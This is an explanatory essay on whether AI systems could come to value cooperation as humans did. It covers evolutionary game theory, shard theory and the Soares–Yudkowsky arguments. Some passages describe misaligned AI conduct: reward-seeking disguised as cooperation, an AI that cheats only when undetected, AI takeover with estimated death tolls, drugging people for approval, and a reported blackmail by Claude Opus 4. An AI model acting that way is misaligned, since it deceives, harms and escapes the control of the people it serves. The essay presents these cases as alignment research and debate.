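# How the evolution of human cooperation differs from AI training and AI competition in forming values

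## How natural selection turned useful cooperation into something people value

People cooperate with relatives and friends, and also with strangers they do not expect to meet again. Evolutionary biologists trace this tendency to natural selection, the process by which heritable traits that lead to more copies of themselves become more common in a population. On their account, people who shared food and kept promises left more descendants on average than people who did not, so the tendency spread. Yet people also cooperate when it leaves them worse off. In *Passions within Reason* (1988), the economist Robert Frank notes that travellers tip in restaurants they will never visit again, donors give anonymously, and many people do not cheat even when they are certain that nobody would find out. In laboratory experiments, a fair share of players cooperate in a single game with a stranger, although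 defecting would earn them more money.

Cooperation spread because it was useful, but people now care about it apart from its use. Philosophers distinguish instrumental value (an agent cares about something only because it serves another aim) from intrinsic value (an agent cares about it for its own sake). Natural selection has no aims, and it produced people who valued cooperation intrinsically from the start, so nobody's aims had to change. Some researchers think that AI systems could come to value cooperation by a comparable route, and others think that the human route depended on circumstances AI systems will not share. Judging between these views requires knowing what the human process consisted of and which parts of it have a counterpart in how AI is made.

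### What selection requires

Darwin used wolves as an example. Wolves with longer legs run faster, catch more prey and starve less often, so they leave more offspring, who inherit the long legs. Over enough generations, long legs become normal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* gives the standard list of requirements for this process, which the biologist Richard Lewontin drew up in the 1970s. Individuals must differ (variation). Offspring must resemble their parents more than they resemble other individuals (inheritance). And variants must differ in fitness, the number of descendants their bearers leave relative to others.

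Meeting the three requirements does not guarantee that a trait will spread. Suppose that some helpful parents have many children who do not take after them, while other helpful parents have few children who do. On average, helpfulness then goes with large families and runs in families, but it need not spread. The philosopher Samir Okasha therefore requires that the parents with more offspring be the ones whose offspring carry the trait. This is usually analyzed with the Price equation, an identity that splits the change in a trait's average into selection and change during transmission. A population can also meet all three requirements without changing, for instance when each of two types does better while it is the rarer one.

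Nothing on the list is specific to genes or even to living things. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, writers have applied the theory to cultural ideas and the immune system, and one physicist has applied it to quantum mechanics. AI models are therefore not ruled out just because they are software.

### Why a trait spread and what its bearer wants

Parental love shows that the reason a feeling evolved can differ from what it makes people want. Parents who fed and guarded their children had more surviving descendants, which is why parental love is common. But a father who sits up all night with a feverish child does so because he loves the child and wants the child to get well, not because he wants to spread his genes. Learning why parental love evolved would give him no reason to go back to bed. Adoptive parents, whose children did not inherit their genes, sit up in the same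 way.

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen (2026) calls such feelings "vicarious selectors", a term from the psychologist Donald Campbell. When a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry, the taste stands in for the selection that would otherwise have removed the animal. Such feelings can also mislead, since some sweet fruit is poisonous and an animal that likes sweetness will eat it. Selection removes the mistakes that are systematic and harmful enough to matter, and leaves the rest. What evolved creatures want therefore doesn't fully match what would serve their fitness, and a good deal of human kindness may be part of that mismatch.

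### Why cooperation was a puzzle

Love of one's own children is easy to account for. Kindness to others is harder, and the prisoner's dilemma, a game for two players, shows why. The mathematician Albert Tucker gave it its name and its story about prison sentences, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*. Each player either cooperates or defects, without knowing what the other will do. The payoffs to the first player are:

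| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First player cooperates** | 4 | 0 |
| **First player defects** | 6 | 2 |

Whatever the second player does, the first earns 2 more by defecting: 6 instead of 4 if the second cooperates, and 2 instead of 0 if the second defects. The second player faces the same choice, so two self-interested players end with 2 each when they could have had 4. Cooperating lowers a player's own earnings by 2 and raises the partner's by 4.

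If the payoffs stand for offspring and the members of a large population are paired at random, defectors have on average 2 more offspring than cooperators, however many cooperators there are. Cooperation therefore dies out, even though everyone is worse off without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* describes the same problem in monkeys that give alarm calls. The caller draws the predator's attention while silent monkeys benefit from the warning, so selection should favour silence. For cooperation to evolve, the pairing must have been less random, or the same pairs must have played repeatedly.

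Kinship does the first. The biologist William Hamilton showed in 1964 that selection can favour a costly act of help when *rb* > *c*, where *c* is the cost to the helper, *b* the benefit to the recipient, and *r* their relatedness, roughly the chance that they share a given gene by descent. With the payoffs above, *b* is 4 and *c* is 2, so *r* must exceed one half. Helping a full sibling, whose relatedness is exactly one half, therefore only breaks even, and for selection to favour helping a first cousin, whose relatedness is one eighth, the benefit would have to be more than eight times the cost. Biologists later noticed that if relatives also compete with one another for the same food or territory, the recipient's extra offspring crowd out other relatives, and the advantage of helping can vanish.

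In *The Evolution of Reciprocal Altruism*, Trivers (1971) argued that helping a non-relative can benefit the helper if the recipient later returns the favour. Suppose two players have a 95% chance of another round after each one, so they play 20 rounds on average, and one player cooperates until the other defects, then always defects. The other player earns an average total of 80 by always cooperating, but only 44 by always defecting, with 6 in the first round and 2 in each later round. With these payoffs, cooperating earns more whenever the chance of another round is above one half. The political scientist Robert Axelrod invited experts to submit computer programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. One of the simplest programs, tit for tat, won by cooperating first and then copying its partner's last move. Some birds behave in a similar way. Stevens and Duque (2016) report an experiment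 in which 32 pairs of flycatchers could help either of two neighbouring pairs attack an owl. Thirty joined the neighbours who had helped them before, two stayed at their nest, and none joined the neighbours who had not helped.

Neither mechanism explains why people tip a waiter in a distant city who is not a relative and whom they will not see again. Some researchers suggest that such encounters were so rare in the past that people never evolved to treat them differently. That is possible, but it is hard to reconcile with experiments in which players adjust quite accurately to the odds that a game will continue. People can tell one-off encounters from repeated ones, and some still cooperate in the one-off kind. Other researchers point to cultural group selection, in which norms spread because the groups that hold them outlast, absorb or are imitated by other groups. Whichever mechanism mattered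 most, it had to act through people's psychology.

### Why a feeling and not a calculation

Feelings can lead people to cooperate without working out the long-run return on every favour. Nobody can compute how sharing a meal today will affect the number of their great-grandchildren, and many chances to help or cheat are gone within seconds, so it helps that feelings act quickly. Frank compares them with hunger. Low blood sugar makes a person hungry, and the hunger makes the person eat, with no reasoning about nutrition. Trivers had already proposed that friendship, gratitude, sympathy, trust and some aspects of guilt are adaptations that regulate reciprocity. His list also includes suspicion, moralistic aggression and some forms of hypocrisy, so the pressures that produced human kindness produced these traits too.

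Feelings also make up for impatience. In the repeated game with a 95% chance of another round, an impatient player might give each round only half the weight of the one before. To this player, cooperation looks worth about 7.6 and defection about 7.8, so defecting seems better, although cooperation would earn nearly twice as much over the whole game. A small, immediate pang of guilt is enough to make cooperation the more attractive choice. In *Robert Frank’s Passions Within Reason*, the economist Jason Collins (2012) highlights Frank's claim that these feelings matter most for people who discount the future heavily. *Virtue is a grace*, an essay in the magazine Prospect, similarly describes moral feelings as leading people to choose ultimate reward over immediate self-interest.

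Feelings are often visible to other people in a way that private calculations are not. A blush may give away a lie, and Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, observed that being known as someone who blushes can be a great advantage. The feeling then works as a commitment device, which is anything that binds an agent in advance to an act it would later be tempted not to perform. Rosenstock and O'Connor (2018), in *When It's Good to Feel Bad*, built a mathematical model of guilt. Players meet repeatedly in a prisoner's dilemma and sometimes defect by accident, which can lead two well-meaning partners to retaliate endlessly. Players with a disposition that represents guilt give up some payoff to apologise, and they forgive others who apologise. "Fakers" apologise but keep defecting. The guilty disposition evolves more readily when partners meet many times,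 when apologising doesn't reduce payoffs too much, and when guilt is hard to fake.

Once feelings motivate cooperation, people respond to the situation as they see it, without considering the evolutionary benefit. The waiter in the distant city was kind and is waiting for a tip, so the traveller would feel shabby leaving nothing. This could be a misfire, like eating the sweet poisonous fruit. Frank thinks it is more than a misfire, because people maintain an honest character through practice and others can partly detect it, so tipping helps the traveller remain someone others trust. In either case, the traveller values fairness for its own sake.

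Cooperation may not need such feelings. Rosenstock and O'Connor point out that giraffes evolved long necks to reach leaves, which does not mean that long necks were the only way for them to eat. Their model identifies conditions under which guilt could benefit those who feel it. It doesn't show whether another kind of mind could cooperate reliably without guilt, and an AI might.

### How a language model is made

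A large language model, the type of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer feeds the network an enormous quantity of human writing, and at each point the network assigns a probability to every word that might come next. A method called gradient descent then changes every weight slightly in the direction computed to reduce error. To predict text well, the model has to learn a great deal about how people bargain, apologise and blame one another. Heylighen argues that models absorb human values in this way along with human knowledge. At the start of human evolution, there were no earlier moralists to learn from.

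In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The grader may be a person, a second model that imitates people's ratings, or an automatic test, such as whether a piece of code runs. What the model comes to value can differ from what training rewards, much as parental love differs from fitness. Training that rewards cooperative answers might produce a model that cares about cooperating. It might also produce reward-seeking, a tendency to aim at whatever the grader will score highly, and the two can look the same during training.

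Developers then usually freeze the weights, so conversations with users do not change them. Anyone who holds the weights can copy them exactly. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, note that copying lets developers spread the vast cost of training over millions of running instances. A later model may start from an earlier one's weights or reuse its data and methods. A series of models connected in this way is a lineage.

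Heylighen considers reinforcement learning a more efficient form of the trial and error that drives evolution, but he denies that the systems it produces have values of their own. He thinks caring about anything begins with an organism's need to keep itself alive, whereas a language model has only "acquired preferences". This difference is a good reason to expect AI values to differ from human ones in content and origin. It is a weaker reason to think AI values could never be intrinsic, because an agent can care about something for its own sake however it came to care.

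Variation, inheritance and differences in reproduction are only a starting point for comparing humans with AI, since they apply to the legs of wolves as much as to human sympathy. Cooperative feelings spread among humans under more specific conditions. The disagreement about AI is largely over which of those conditions mattered, and whether AI systems meet them or could come to value cooperation without them.

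| Condition | Humans | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Mostly blind: mutation and the mixing of genes | Computed changes to weights; developers' choices |
| Inheritance | Genes from two parents; learning from others | Exact copies of weights; reused data and methods |
| Readability of minds | Partial, through faces, voices and reputation | Weights open to their developer, but only partly understood |
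| Balance of power | Rough equality between adults in small bands | Depends on computing power and access; may be very unequal |
| Change of roles | Everyone is young, and may fall ill or grow old | Roles assigned by developers and users; may stay fixed |
| Group competition | Long rivalry between bands and tribes | Rivalry between companies and between states |
| Number of generations | Thousands | Few models per lineage, with very many training steps each |

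## The case that AI systems could come to value cooperation as humans did

On the most hopeful view, AI systems that deal with other agents would come to care about them for much the same reasons that people did. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, summarizes this view in *Niceness is unnatural* (2022), though he rejects it. According to the view, an AI develops through training, and if that training surrounds it with agents that have desires of their own and rewards it for getting along with them, there may be few ways for it to do well. Adopting kindness as a goal may be a common one. This outcome is uncertain, but on this view it is likely enough that developers who aim for it could succeed. Soares tentatively attributes the view to Divia Eden, John Wentworth and the writers behind shard theory, an account of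 how values form.

As an argument, it runs as follows:

1. Capable agents that meet repeatedly gain from cooperating.
2. Learning processes strengthen the dispositions that bring this gain. Natural selection does so over generations, and reinforcement learning does so during training.
3. A simple, general disposition, such as caring about one's partners, is easier to learn than a calculation of when cooperating pays.
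4. An agent with this disposition goes on helping its partners even when it gets nothing in return. Some of its care is therefore intrinsic.

### Why selfishness did not take over

If pure selfishness were the better strategy among humans, psychopaths, who feel little guilt or empathy, should have left more descendants until everyone was like them, but that has not happened. Soares reports that this is because people notice both cheats and partners who want a deal but don't care about them, and such partners do worse. Caring about others is an advantage when they can verify it, as with the blush in Frank's example.

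The investor Paul Graham, for example, has written that his wife Jessica Livingston, with whom he started the startup funder Y Combinator, sees through almost any faker immediately. The founders she interviewed knew that she was judging them, and a dishonest one only had to behave well for the length of a meeting, but apparently many couldn't. If faking is that hard, actually caring may be the easiest way to convince others that one cares.

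Graham's story is only an anecdote, and it would leave out any faker who fooled Livingston. The rarity of psychopathy is better evidence, but psychopaths still exist, and a few exploiters may do well in a mostly trusting population. People also evolved among judges about as clever as themselves, whereas an AI much more capable than its partners might easily fake what a human can't.

### How a reward could become a value

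Shard theory offers a mechanism by which an agent could come to care about what brings it rewards. According to *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Alex Turner and Quintin Pope regard human values as "contextually activated influences on decision-making", or shards. Suppose a man tells a joke and his friend smiles. The smile triggers a reward in the man's brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to meet his friend. After many such meetings, he has a lasting inclination towards the friend, which is strongest in situations like the ones that formed it.

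Turner and Pope use the example of a baby and a pouch of apple juice to explain why a person who finds helping a friend rewarding could come to value the friend and not the reward. The baby grabs a pouch in front of her and tastes sugar. The taste is rewarding, so she becomes more likely to grab the next pouch. Later she happens to turn round, finds another pouch and drinks it, and so learns to turn round for juice. Once she can plan, she makes plans to get juice. The thought "this will trigger my sugar reward" never helped her get juice, so the reward never strengthened that thought. As an adult she would refuse a wire that triggered the reward directly, because she would foresee drinking less juice. If friendship works the same way, a person can learn to help friends because helping is rewarding and end up caring about the friends. Turner and Pope describe the details of the juice story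 as speculation, and their account leaves out much of what people learn by imitation and moral reflection.

On this account, natural selection supplied some simple rewards, and each person's values then formed within one lifetime. AI training would resemble a childhood more than evolution, and an AI would not need thousands of generations to acquire values. Pope made this comparison in a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP. He thinks brains and language models both learn mostly by predicting what comes next, with a smaller amount of reinforcement learning.

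Nobody has a complete list of what matters in human values, so Pope thinks developers should imitate the process that formed them as closely as they can. He compares this to copying a painting. A photograph reproduces the colours more exactly, but a second painter also reproduces the texture of the brushstrokes and the smell of the paint, which may matter. Pope doesn't think imitating the human process guarantees a good result. He points out that some humans are evil, so a theory that ruled out evil would be wrong about humans.

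### Whether caring is simpler than calculating

Much of the argument depends on the claim that general dispositions are easier to learn, which Pope defends with the example of honesty. Neural networks tend to learn rules whose output changes little when the input changes slightly, and "always be honest" is such a rule. A model that lies only when it can get away with it has to estimate in every conversation whether the person will notice, and a small detail can change the answer. For the same reason, caring about every partner would be simpler than working out whom to exploit.

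Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast, objected that a model could also follow the rule of doing whatever people will rate highly, which would be reward-seeking. Pope agreed that training pushes a model towards highly rated behaviour, but he expects the model to pick up the habits that earned the ratings rather than a desire for ratings, just as the baby comes to want juice.

Simplicity doesn't settle this disagreement. Pope accepts that a model that gave the same answer to every question would be simpler than an honest one, and that developers avoid getting such a model only because it does badly in training. Simplicity can therefore only help predict which of the rules that do well in training a model will learn. Suppose an AI negotiator's training partners always find out when it cheats. It could get a perfect score by caring about its partners, by keeping every agreement, or by never cheating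 when it expects to be caught. To find out which rule it had learned, developers would have to test it with a partner who couldn't check whether it cheated.

A maze experiment that Pope described to AXRP shows how training an AI to care could go wrong. Researchers trained an agent to reach cheese in the upper right of a maze, then moved the cheese, and the agent still headed for the upper right. Turner's group later found that it had learned to go to the cheese when the cheese was nearby and to the upper right otherwise. Pope finds this encouraging, because the agent kept doing what it had done in training. It is less encouraging for anyone hoping to train care, because the agent had partly learned something that merely coincided with its intended goal.

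### Miller's proposal to learn from genes

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller has proposed studying how genes align animal brains. Genes have no understanding, yet they build brains that are far quicker and more flexible than genes are, and that mostly lead animals to survive and reproduce. Miller thinks humans may soon be in a similar position with AI systems much more capable than themselves. Engineers have already borrowed ideas from biology, such as neural networks, to make AI more capable, and he suggests they also borrow from it to make AI safe.

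A simulation that David Ackley and Michael Littman published in 1991 illustrates the process. Their creatures lived among predators, food and obstacles. Each creature had one neural network that chose its actions and another that rated situations as good or bad. It learned to repeat actions that led to situations the second network rated as good. The environment supplied no rewards. Genes fixed the rating network, so a creature that inherited a bad one could learn to run towards predators. Selection took many generations to produce ratings that led creatures to learn useful behaviour.

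Miller argues that this process has given real animals many separate motives and no master goal. A gazelle wants to eat green shoots and to avoid the lion watching it, and the stronger motive determines what it does. He would therefore divide the problem of AI safety into parts. Work on AI systems that share energy and computing power with humans might draw on food-sharing among primates, and work on childcare robots might draw on human groups in which adults look after other people's children.

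Miller disagrees with shard theory. He thinks a few simple rewards could not produce human values. If he is right, rewarding an AI for cooperation in general may leave out much of what makes people kind. He is also pessimistic about getting the rewards right quickly, because quadrillions of animals died after learning the wrong things. Those deaths are weaker evidence that the problem is hard than they seem, since natural selection solves easy problems by trial and error too. A better reason for caution is that motivations that once helped people pass on their genes can stop doing so in new surroundings. For example, hardly any men today try to father hundreds of children by donating sperm, though they could.

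### Copying human attitudes through text

The four-step argument is about what a learning process would produce under the right conditions, so it would apply equally to an AI that had never read human writing. A different argument is that AI systems can copy cooperative values from humans. If Heylighen is right that language models absorb human values from text, they start with attitudes that took thousands of generations to develop. Someone could accept this and still expect competition among AI systems to produce only ruthlessness.

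The two claims need different evidence. The rarity of psychopathy is evidence about what selection produces, but not about what a model picks up from text. For the copying claim, Pope offers informal tests of OpenAI's models, from text-davinci-001 to GPT-4. He asked each model to imagine that it was an AI considering experimental brain surgery on someone and had first simulated the patient's reaction. The simulated patient was delighted, admitted that they would never have agreed beforehand, and urged the AI to operate on the real person. The two earliest models went along with this. Text-davinci-003 answered that it would want to consult experts, and GPT-4's answer identified the extreme change in the patient's preferences as a reason to worry.

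Pope doubts that OpenAI trained its models on puzzles like this one. If Pope is right, GPT-4 picked up a fairly subtle piece of human moral caution without anyone teaching it directly. The test shows that GPT-4 could recognise a good answer, but a model can do that without caring about patients.

Human text also contains cruelty. A model trained only on text can continue a saint's letter or a torturer's, depending on the prompt, and Pope remarks that such models arguably have broader values than people do. Later training narrows the range. Rewarding a model for being helpful and harmless probably makes it kinder, but rewarding it for winning at other people's expense could undo the effect. An AI can acquire human attitudes without repeated meetings, a balance of power or any of the other conditions under which humans acquired them. Whether it keeps those attitudes may still depend on what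 later training and competition reward.

### What very slight care would achieve

Even if neither route gives AI systems anything like human kindness, they might still care about humans a little. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued for this weaker claim in online replies to Soares. He measures an agent's kindness by the share of its resources it would spend helping weaker agents get what they want. Humanity's resources come to roughly $100 trillion a year, so a trillionth is $100 and a millionth is $100 million. Christiano thinks people would spend well over a millionth on creatures too weak to offer anything in return, and he finds it odd to be confident that an AI would spend less than a trillionth.

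Christiano argues that people have many loosely related preferences, and that an AI with a similar jumble would have many chances for at least one of them to be kind. Competition would be unlikely to remove such a small preference, because acting on it takes very few resources. Developers also train AI systems to imitate people and reward them for treating people well, which makes kindness more likely. Opponents reply that human kindness came from a long list of accidents. Christiano answers that if ten separate accidents each made humans a little kinder, a different sort of mind would probably have had some helpful accidents too.

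He concedes that natural selection shaped human feelings before people were clever enough to manage without them, whereas developers keep training AI systems as they become more capable. Kindness would disappear if it were a serious handicap in training for long enough. Another difficulty is that humans are only one example, and not a wholly reassuring one. People spend some money on protecting animals and far more on eating them, so a slight concern for others may count for little against a stronger desire that harms them.

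In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates that if AI systems seized power from humans, keeping people alive would probably delay the AIs' industrial expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. Caring very slightly about humans could therefore be enough to stop them from killing everyone as a by-product of that expansion. It would probably not protect people whose deaths helped the AIs take power. It might not protect the Earth either, since the AIs could boil the oceans and keep the survivors in a shelter. AIs that were in a great hurry, or were racing one another, might not accept even a month's delay.

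Greenblatt gives an 85% chance that the AIs would have at least a slight motive to keep humans alive, including cases in which they don't care about humans but expect someone else to reward them for sparing people. He gives a 20% chance that a slight motive would not be enough, which leaves about a 70% chance (0.85 × 0.8) that the AIs have a motive and it is enough. Counting the other ways people could die, he expects such a takeover to kill about half of humanity, with a 25% chance of extinction. A reader who replied to Redwood Research gave at most a 10–15% chance that the AIs would care even a little. All of these numbers are guesses, and there is little evidence to choose between them.

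Christiano's claim is compatible with a very bad future. He put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%, and the survivors would have lost control over what happened next. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky dispute even the limited comfort the claim offers. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they reply that acting nicely 95% of the time does not make an AI 95% nice.

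## The case that human kindness depended on conditions AI lacks

Soares and Yudkowsky doubt that AI systems will care about people even slightly, because they think human kindness came from an unusual history. In *Niceness is unnatural*, Soares accepts that kindness helped human ancestors leave more children, presumably by making it easier to form alliances and win trust, but he denies that similar pressure would make an AI kind. He argues that other traits could bring the same benefits, that many details of human kindness could have turned out differently, and that empathy may depend on how human brains happen to work. He also thinks that an AI that noticed conflicts among its aims might resolve them by discarding whatever kindness it had.

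### Other ways to win trust

Two traders who care about each other can do business without fear of being cheated. But a trader who cares nothing for her partner can be just as safe to deal with if she has kept every agreement for thirty years and would lose her livelihood by breaking one. Soares counts such a record of honesty among the substitutes for kindness, along with a mind that others can read. Unlike two people, two AI systems with different aims might also merge by building a single successor that pursues both sets of aims.

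Because substitutes for kindness exist, an AI could cooperate without being kind, but we can't infer from this how often training would produce a substitute rather than kindness. People have long had reputations to protect, and they evolved sympathy anyway. One commenter on Soares's essay noted that Soares only presumes kindness worked through alliances, and that the ability to form alliances may itself depend on parts of kindness. They wanted experiments to settle the matter.

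Kindness and its substitutes would lead to different behavior if circumstances changed. The trader with the perfect record would have no reason to help her partner if he went bankrupt, whereas a friend would. Humans could end up in the partner's position if AI systems no longer gained anything from dealing with them.

### The details of human kindness

An AI might still solve the problem of trust as humans did, by adopting some of its partners' aims. Soares asks how much of those aims it would adopt, how long its patience would last, which kinds of cheating it would notice, and where it would draw the line between tolerating someone and being friends. Human psychology has already settled these questions for people, but an AI might settle them differently. Most people forgive a friend who forgets a birthday and drop one who steals from them, while an AI might do the reverse. People also know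 roughly how power corrupts other people, so they have audits and term limits, but power might corrupt an AI in a way that nobody had thought to guard against.

In *Human Values Are Contingent*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine aliens who became good at mathematics before they lived in large groups. Such aliens might feel loyalty in exact proportion to relatedness, with a quarter as much for someone who shares 12.5% of their descent as for someone who shares 50%, and never feel anything for a stranger. In humans, love of family, friends and partners merged into a general goodwill. Yudkowsky and Soares think this happened because human ancestors needed allies before they were clever enough to reason explicitly about alliances. A capable AI could do that reasoning while its values were still forming.

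Human kindness also depended on accidents of culture. Yudkowsky and Soares credit Christianity with a large part in ending slavery, because it taught that all people were equal before God. They would like to think that humanity would have reached this conclusion anyway, but they doubt it. Christians also kept slaves for many centuries, which suggests that belief in equality before God helped end slavery only when other circumstances were right.

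### Empathy and the same kind of brain

People wince when they see someone else drop a rock on their own toe. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that this reaction goes back to tribal politics, when human ancestors had to work out who was a friend and who was about to betray them. Brains are hard to predict, but these ancestors had brains much like one another's, so they could imagine being the other person and see what thoughts followed. This imagining spills over into the imaginer's own feelings, so another person's pain hurts a little. Natural selection may later have reused the same machinery for thinking about oneself.

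An AI can't start by imagining how a rock dropped on its own foot would feel, because it has no toes and no nerves that signal pain. It has to learn about humans as something unlike itself, so it might learn to predict exactly how much a burn hurts without having any internal reaction like a wince. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the true history of empathy is probably more complicated than this. Soares uses empathy as an example of a more general claim, that even under the same incentives, a different kind of mind may come to value different things. He doesn't conclude that AI systems will definitely lack empathy.

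Imagine that a person and an AI both answer calls at a help desk and get praise when callers hang up satisfied. The person may grow fond of the callers. The AI may come to value short calls, the words "thank you", or closed tickets. All of these accompany satisfied callers, so the praise would strengthen any of them. Another of the book's supplements makes the same point about an AI trained to paint a barn red, which might end up liking bright colours, smooth arm movements or approving looks. Which of these useful subgoals becomes an intrinsic value depends on how the mind works, and humans are the only example Soares's opponents have of a mind that came to value kindness this way.

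### What the contraception example shows

Yudkowsky and Soares also use evolution to argue that training an AI to do something doesn't make the AI want it. People who wanted sex left more descendants than people who didn't, so the desire became nearly universal. For most of human history, sex often led to children whether or not people wanted them. Then people invented reliable contraception, and hundreds of millions now use it, knowing that it means fewer descendants. In an early essay, *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky asked why natural selection had made brains that would invent condoms, when brains that cared only about fitness would have left more copies of their genes.

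*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025) argues, in the economist Robin Hanson's paraphrase, that hardly anyone could have foreseen people's liking for ice cream, sucralose (a sweetener with no nutritional value) or sex with contraception (*If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, 2025). Ancestors who looked for energy-rich food were more likely to survive, but they passed on a taste for sugar, which their descendants learned to satisfy without the energy (AI Frontiers, *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, 2025). An AI trained to win people's approval might similarly find that it could get more approval by drugging them.

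Like parental love, contraception shows a gap between what a process selects for and what the resulting minds want. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that the gap was small while sweet and fatty foods were good for people, and became large once technology gave them Oreos. He expects the helpfulness of today's AI systems to fail in the same way when they have more options. The argument doesn't require that evolution wanted anything. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares (writing as So8res, 2022) also separates it from two stronger claims, neither of which contraception supports: that an AI that cared about goodness only as much as people care about fitness would produce a bad future, and that AI systems won't be kind by default. The gap can also lead to behaviour people like, as it may have done with the traveller who tips a waiter in a distant place.

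Hanson objects that the argument would also count against humanity's descendants, since selection and culture will change them too and nobody can predict what they will want either. Yudkowsky and Soares's account of empathy suggests a reply: a great-grandchild with strange opinions will still have a human brain and will still wince at other people's pain. Hanson sees less of a difference between descendants and AI because he thinks culture can greatly change what humans want.

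Falk Lieder, replying to Hanson's essay, disputes that ice cream and contraception were unpredictable. He argues that any mind with limited powers has to detect useful things by a few rough signs, so it will respond to new things that show the same signs. If that is right, developers could predict many of the ways an AI's training will misfire and keep the AI out of situations where that would happen. Erich Grunewald replied that this argument works for ice cream but not for poetry, chess or monasticism. If so, developers might know that training will misfire without knowing how. And if Pope is right that evolution is a poor model for AI training, developers can learn even less from the human example.

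### Byrnes on innate social drives

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who mostly studies human social instincts, agrees with the shard theorists that AI training resembles learning within a lifetime more than it resembles evolution. But he thinks most people learn to care about others only because they are born with specific drives that lead them to. Without such drives, a learner ends up indifferent, just as people don't care whether a tree has an odd or an even number of leaves. Their concern for a stranger's pain therefore needs an explanation. On this view, an AI that learned mainly from rewards would care about people only if someone had built in a drive that led it to.

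Psychopaths are some evidence for Byrnes's view. Many grow up in ordinary families, hear the same stories as other children and learn to recognize what other people feel. If ordinary rewards and upbringing were enough to produce care, it would be hard to explain why these people lack it. Byrnes thinks that even absorbing a culture depends on innate drives, since people more readily pick up the habits of those they look up to. *Human Values Are Contingent* also rejects the idea of raising an AI like a child, because the effect of an upbringing depends on the kind of brain the child has.

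Byrnes doesn't want developers to copy the human drives exactly, because for all he knows, they work only in a creature with a human body that grows up at human speed in a human family. He would rather understand them well enough to adapt them, or to find a different design with a similar result. He strongly opposes trying to evolve kind AI systems by blind search in a world where they benefit from cooperating. Another commenter on Soares's essay argued that the accidents of human evolution matter only through the brain they produced, so someone who understood that brain could reproduce its kindness without DNA or slow neurons. If so, these accidents are a good reason not to expect kindness to appear on its own in AI, but a weaker reason to think nobody could build it.

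### How often care has evolved

One commenter thought Soares should have called his essay "Niceness is contingent", because kindness occurs often and reliably in nature. Parental care has evolved many times, in birds, mammals, and some fish, frogs and insects. Vampire bats feed hungry roostmates. Because care arises in such different animals, it can't depend on one lucky accident in primate brains.

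But these animals share a lot that an AI lacks. They all reproduce, and they mostly help offspring, relatives or regular companions. Similar behaviour can come from very different rules. A burying beetle feeds its larvae, but it kills any that turn up before its own eggs could have hatched. Ants cooperate in enormous colonies because they are closely related. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that intelligent aliens with the same pattern of kinship might work together very well without any general sense of fellowship. They wouldn't be shocked if only about 1% of alien species cared about creatures unlike themselves, and they think such care is much less likely to appear by itself in an AI.

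John Wentworth, whom Soares named among those with the hopeful view, holds a position in between. He suspects that kindness and cooperation are more likely than human values as a whole to be "natural abstractions", concepts that many kinds of mind would arrive at. He isn't very confident of this, and he agrees with Soares that the human versions may be specific to a world populated mainly by human minds. The animal evidence fits that caution. Care for offspring and companions evolves easily, but humans would need a powerful AI to care for strangers of another kind, which is rare even among animals that look after their young.

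### Whether human text makes up for a different brain

A language model does grow up among human minds, in the sense that it learns from human writing. Its training text contains countless examples of people losing patience, so it doesn't have to settle by chance how long patience should last. This weakens Soares's argument from detail considerably. The book's supplement on human training data concedes that human text helps, but not by much. It compares the help to asking monkeys at typewriters for one act of *Hamlet* instead of all of Shakespeare, which improves the odds enormously but leaves them hopeless. The comparison is poor because monkeys type at random, whereas gradient descent pushes a model towards the text it learns from, so language models can recite *Hamlet*.

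Reciting kind words is easier than caring. *Can't we just train it to act like a human?*, another supplement, observes that an AI that imitates a drunk person doesn't become drunk. Drunkenness depends on alcohol in the blood, but a model that imitates a careful proofreader well enough does find the errors. If a model kept acting kindly in situations unlike any in its training, people would have most of what they want from kindness, whatever the model was like inside, but it is hard to know whether a model would do this.

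Viteri argues in *Nature < Nurture for AIs* that for a sufficiently capable AI, the training data and procedure matter more than the transistors and the design of the network. A commenter on the essay replied that a model trained to predict conversations would say "I'm hungry" when other people would be hungry, not because it was hungry. If its makers gave it an internal hunger signal, it would learn to ignore the signal because it wouldn't help predict what other people say. Such a model could describe sympathy perfectly without having any feelings of its own that someone else's pain could trigger.

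A language model could still use the same machinery to represent itself and others. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that human ancestors first learned to imagine other people, then used the same machinery to think about themselves. A language model also learns to represent people first, during pretraining, before developers train it to speak as an assistant. It may represent the assistant using what it has learned about people. That would give it the shared machinery Soares thinks empathy requires, but not the pain he thinks is also necessary.

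An experiment from 2025 suggests that models learn human character traits in clusters. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues trained language models to write flawed code, and the models also began to call themselves Nazis. If models learn bad traits together, they may learn good ones together too, and training a model in one kind of decency could bring others with it. Yudkowsky and Soares call the result a positive but minor update in *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, and they expect it to be useful mainly with relatively weak AIs. In *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, they point to cases such as blackmail by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 as signs of alien drives that only mostly coincide with helpfulness. But blackmail is very human behavior, and a model could have learned it from the same text as its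 politeness.

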